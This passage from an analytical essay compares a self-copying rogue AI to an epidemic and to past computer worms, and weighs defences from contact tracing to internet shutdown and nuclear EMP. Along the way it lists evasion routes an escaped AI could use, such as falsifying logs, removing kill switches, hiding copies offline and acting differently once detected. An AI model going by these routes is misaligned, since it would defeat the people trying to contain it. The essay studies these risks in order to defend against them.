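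An AI might do nothing noticeable except copy itself until it had spread widely. Nearly all of its spread would then happen before any visible harm (θ close to 100%), and isolating copies after they did something harmful would be too late. HIV is a closer comparison than SARS because people can carry and transmit it for years before they become ill. Fraser and colleagues estimated that more than 80% of HIV transmission happened before symptoms of AIDS, and concluded that asking patients to avoid risky behaviour and tracing their contacts would have done little to stop the early pandemic.

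Defenders could look for such a system before it caused harm by inspecting what processors are running, much as mass testing during the COVID-19 pandemic found infected people who felt well. This could work well in data centres that keep good records. It would be much harder on millions of privately owned devices, and a very capable AI might learn to pass the inspections.

Defenders could also use a form of contact tracing, since records of network traffic may show where a copy of the AI came from and where it sent its weights. Finding one copy could then lead them to many others. Fraser and colleagues calculated that when isolation is more than 90% effective, tracing contacts can reduce transmission of a disease by up to a further factor of four. Computer records are more exact than human memory, but an AI in control of a machine might delete or falsify them. Tracing would also fall behind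 if copies spread faster than investigators could follow the records.

Defenders might also misjudge their progress. Epidemiologists can estimate R and θ from the first few hundred cases because an infection usually follows a similar course in each patient. An AI, however, could change its behaviour once it noticed people finding its copies. The copies they found might also be worse at hiding than the rest, which would lead defenders to overestimate how easily they could catch the others.

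Thompson and colleagues point out that "under control" can mean eliminating a disease from a region, bringing R below one, or only keeping the number of severe cases manageable. Any of these could be a success against an ordinary computer worm, but a few surviving copies of a superintelligence might be enough to find a new way to spread. A copy that was not running could also survive as a file on a disk, with no visible effect until someone or something started it again.

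### What has stopped worms

The WannaCry worm stopped because of a feature in its own code. In May 2017 it locked the files on more than 200,000 computers for ransom. Before attacking, each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address, and stopped if it received an answer. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the address and registered it for about $11. He did not know at first that this would act as a kill switch, but it prevented most further damage.

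Other people soon released versions without the check. An AI developer could include a kill switch on purpose, but an AI able to change its own software might remove the switch, as Omohundro's argument implies.

The Conficker worm shows that making malware harmless can be much easier than removing it. Conficker began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Infected machines looked for instructions at a new list of web addresses every day. Defenders worked out the addresses in advance and took control of many of them. This technique, called sinkholing, directed the machines to the defenders' servers instead of the criminals'. The criminals abandoned the network, and Conficker never caused the disaster that many had feared.

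*Post-mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the sinkholing. Several countries, including Germany, Australia and Ireland, had set up national programmes to help people clean their computers, but the researchers concluded there was no evidence that these had worked (quoted in The Register, 2015). Differences between countries had more to do with general conditions, such as how developed their technology was and how many people used unlicensed software.

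The owners had little reason to act, because Conficker no longer did anything they would notice. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers also thought the disabled network was too small a threat to be worth cleaning up. But the infections were a sign of poor security, and about 284,000 of the machines also carried GameOver Zeus, another malicious program. A dangerous AI would presumably attract more effort than Conficker once people knew about it, but one that did nothing noticeable might be neglected too.

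Sinkholing might also be much less useful against an AI. It worked against Conficker because the worm depended on outside instructions. An AI with its weights on the infected machine could decide what to do next without them, so defenders would have to remove or isolate every complete copy. The Toronto worm was still partly vulnerable to this kind of defense, because blocking its connections would have left the weaker machines without a model.

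Mirai provides better evidence that a clean-up can succeed. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Michel van Eeten and colleagues studied 220 customers of a medium-sized internet provider whose devices Mirai had infected. The provider left some customers alone, emailed others, and quarantined the rest, who could reach only a few websites until they dealt with the infection. Only quarantine measurably improved the clean-up rate, which reached 92%.

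These devices were hard to clean because owners had to take different steps for different products and had no automatic removal tools like those available for ordinary computers. But more than 87% of infected devices were on home broadband networks, where an internet provider could disconnect them without understanding how they worked.

The provider could find the infections because devices infected with Mirai constantly searched for others to infect, and their traffic reached decoy machines and unused internet addresses that researchers were watching. An AI that chose its targets carefully might never contact either. The Mirai study shows that quarantine works quickly once defenders know where the infections are, but it doesn't show that they could find a hidden AI.

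### Last resorts

If an AI had already spread around the world, removing it from one network at a time might be too slow. RAND's 2025 paper on technical options against a rogue AI considers three drastic measures: releasing other software to fight it, shutting down the global internet, and using nuclear explosions in space to destroy electronics. All three could cause great harm, and none would be certain to work.

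Defensive software might be an AI that hunts for the rogue one, or a simpler program that spreads widely and uses up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Either could act faster than people and reach machines whose owners did nothing. But either would have to enter those machines without permission, and might damage them or use processors that hospitals and power companies needed.

The Welchia worm, released in 2003, is a small-scale precedent for a defending AI. It entered computers infected by another worm, Blaster, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but it created so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself. A defending AI able to defeat a superintelligence would be much more dangerous than Welchia, and people would need a way to contain it too.

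Shutting down the internet would stop copies of the AI from using it to spread or coordinate. In the model of an outbreak, the daily copying rate would fall towards zero, giving defenders time to clean machines. However, existing copies could keep running and might use private networks, radio links or people carrying disks instead. The shutdown would also quickly disrupt payments, deliveries and medical services, and deprive the people searching for the AI of one of their main means of communication. Once the internet returned, any copies they had missed could start spreading again.

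A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. In 1962 an American test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, around 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged several satellites. An explosion at that height has a direct line of sight to about 3% of the Earth's surface. Covering the whole planet would take at least 34 such explosions, even with no overlap, and the pulse would be weaker in some places than in others.

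This would probably do people more harm than the AI could do in its early stages. It could cause a deadly power failure across whole continents. A government that saw the missiles might also mistake them for the start of a nuclear war. Well-shielded machines could survive, including some that held the AI.

These measures would be easier to justify if people knew that the alternative was extinction. But the evidence would probably be least clear at the start, when acting would do the most good. An indifferent AI that had caused no obvious harm might persuade some governments that the danger was exaggerated. By the time its intentions were clear, it might have prepared for all three, for example by storing copies on disconnected machines.

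### Who could switch it off

Most owners can disconnect their own machines, but nobody can disconnect every machine on the internet, which consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks in countries with different laws. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation controls from agents that meet on the open internet, where there is no central authority. An organisation can stop every agent in a system it controls, but control on the open internet depends on agreements and public infrastructure that no single organisation can direct.

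Fraser's formula gives a rough estimate of how much cooperation recall would need. Suppose R is 3, infected machines are spread evenly across all networks, and cooperating networks isolate each copy before it can make another. The outbreak still grows if more than a third of the machines are on networks that do nothing. Stopping it would be even harder if the AI deliberately moved to those networks, or if a government protected it, hoping to gain an advantage.

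If a model's weights are openly available, shutting down every running copy does not eliminate it, because thousands of people may have legally saved the weights and any of them could run it again. A model that escaped because of its own tendencies might escape again, and a malicious person could release it on purpose.

Openness also helps defenders somewhat. They can study how the model tends to behave and search for files that match its weights exactly. But changing a single weight is enough to defeat that search, so defenders would need to recognise the model by its structure or behaviour, which takes more work.

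A superintelligence would be much easier to recall if it relied on large data centres. If it needed thousands of advanced processors, it could not run in the background on household devices. Relatively few places have that much equipment, and they use a lot of electricity. Their operators can cut the power or network connection without understanding the AI. Investigators would also have fewer places to search, and an agreement among the countries with the largest facilities would cover much of the world's most powerful hardware.

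Even so, the operators would have to know what they were running. When OpenAI shut down the models behind the Hugging Face break-in, it at first overlooked one version, although the models were its own and under its control. A data centre company might find it harder to identify a customer's AI, especially if several intermediaries stood between it and the customer or the AI split its work into many small jobs.

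Shutting down a whole data centre would be simple but disruptive, because hospitals, banks and governments may use the same machines. The disruption would grow as society came to depend more on AI, and people might hesitate to accept it.

Better software could also reduce the number of processors a superintelligence needed. Suppose it needs 1,000 at first, and improvements divide that number by three each year, roughly the pace Cunningham and colleagues assume for algorithms. After five years it would need only about four. It would then be much easier to hide, and far more people would own enough equipment to run it. The best time to limit its spread would therefore be while only large data centres could run it and before anyone had published the weights.
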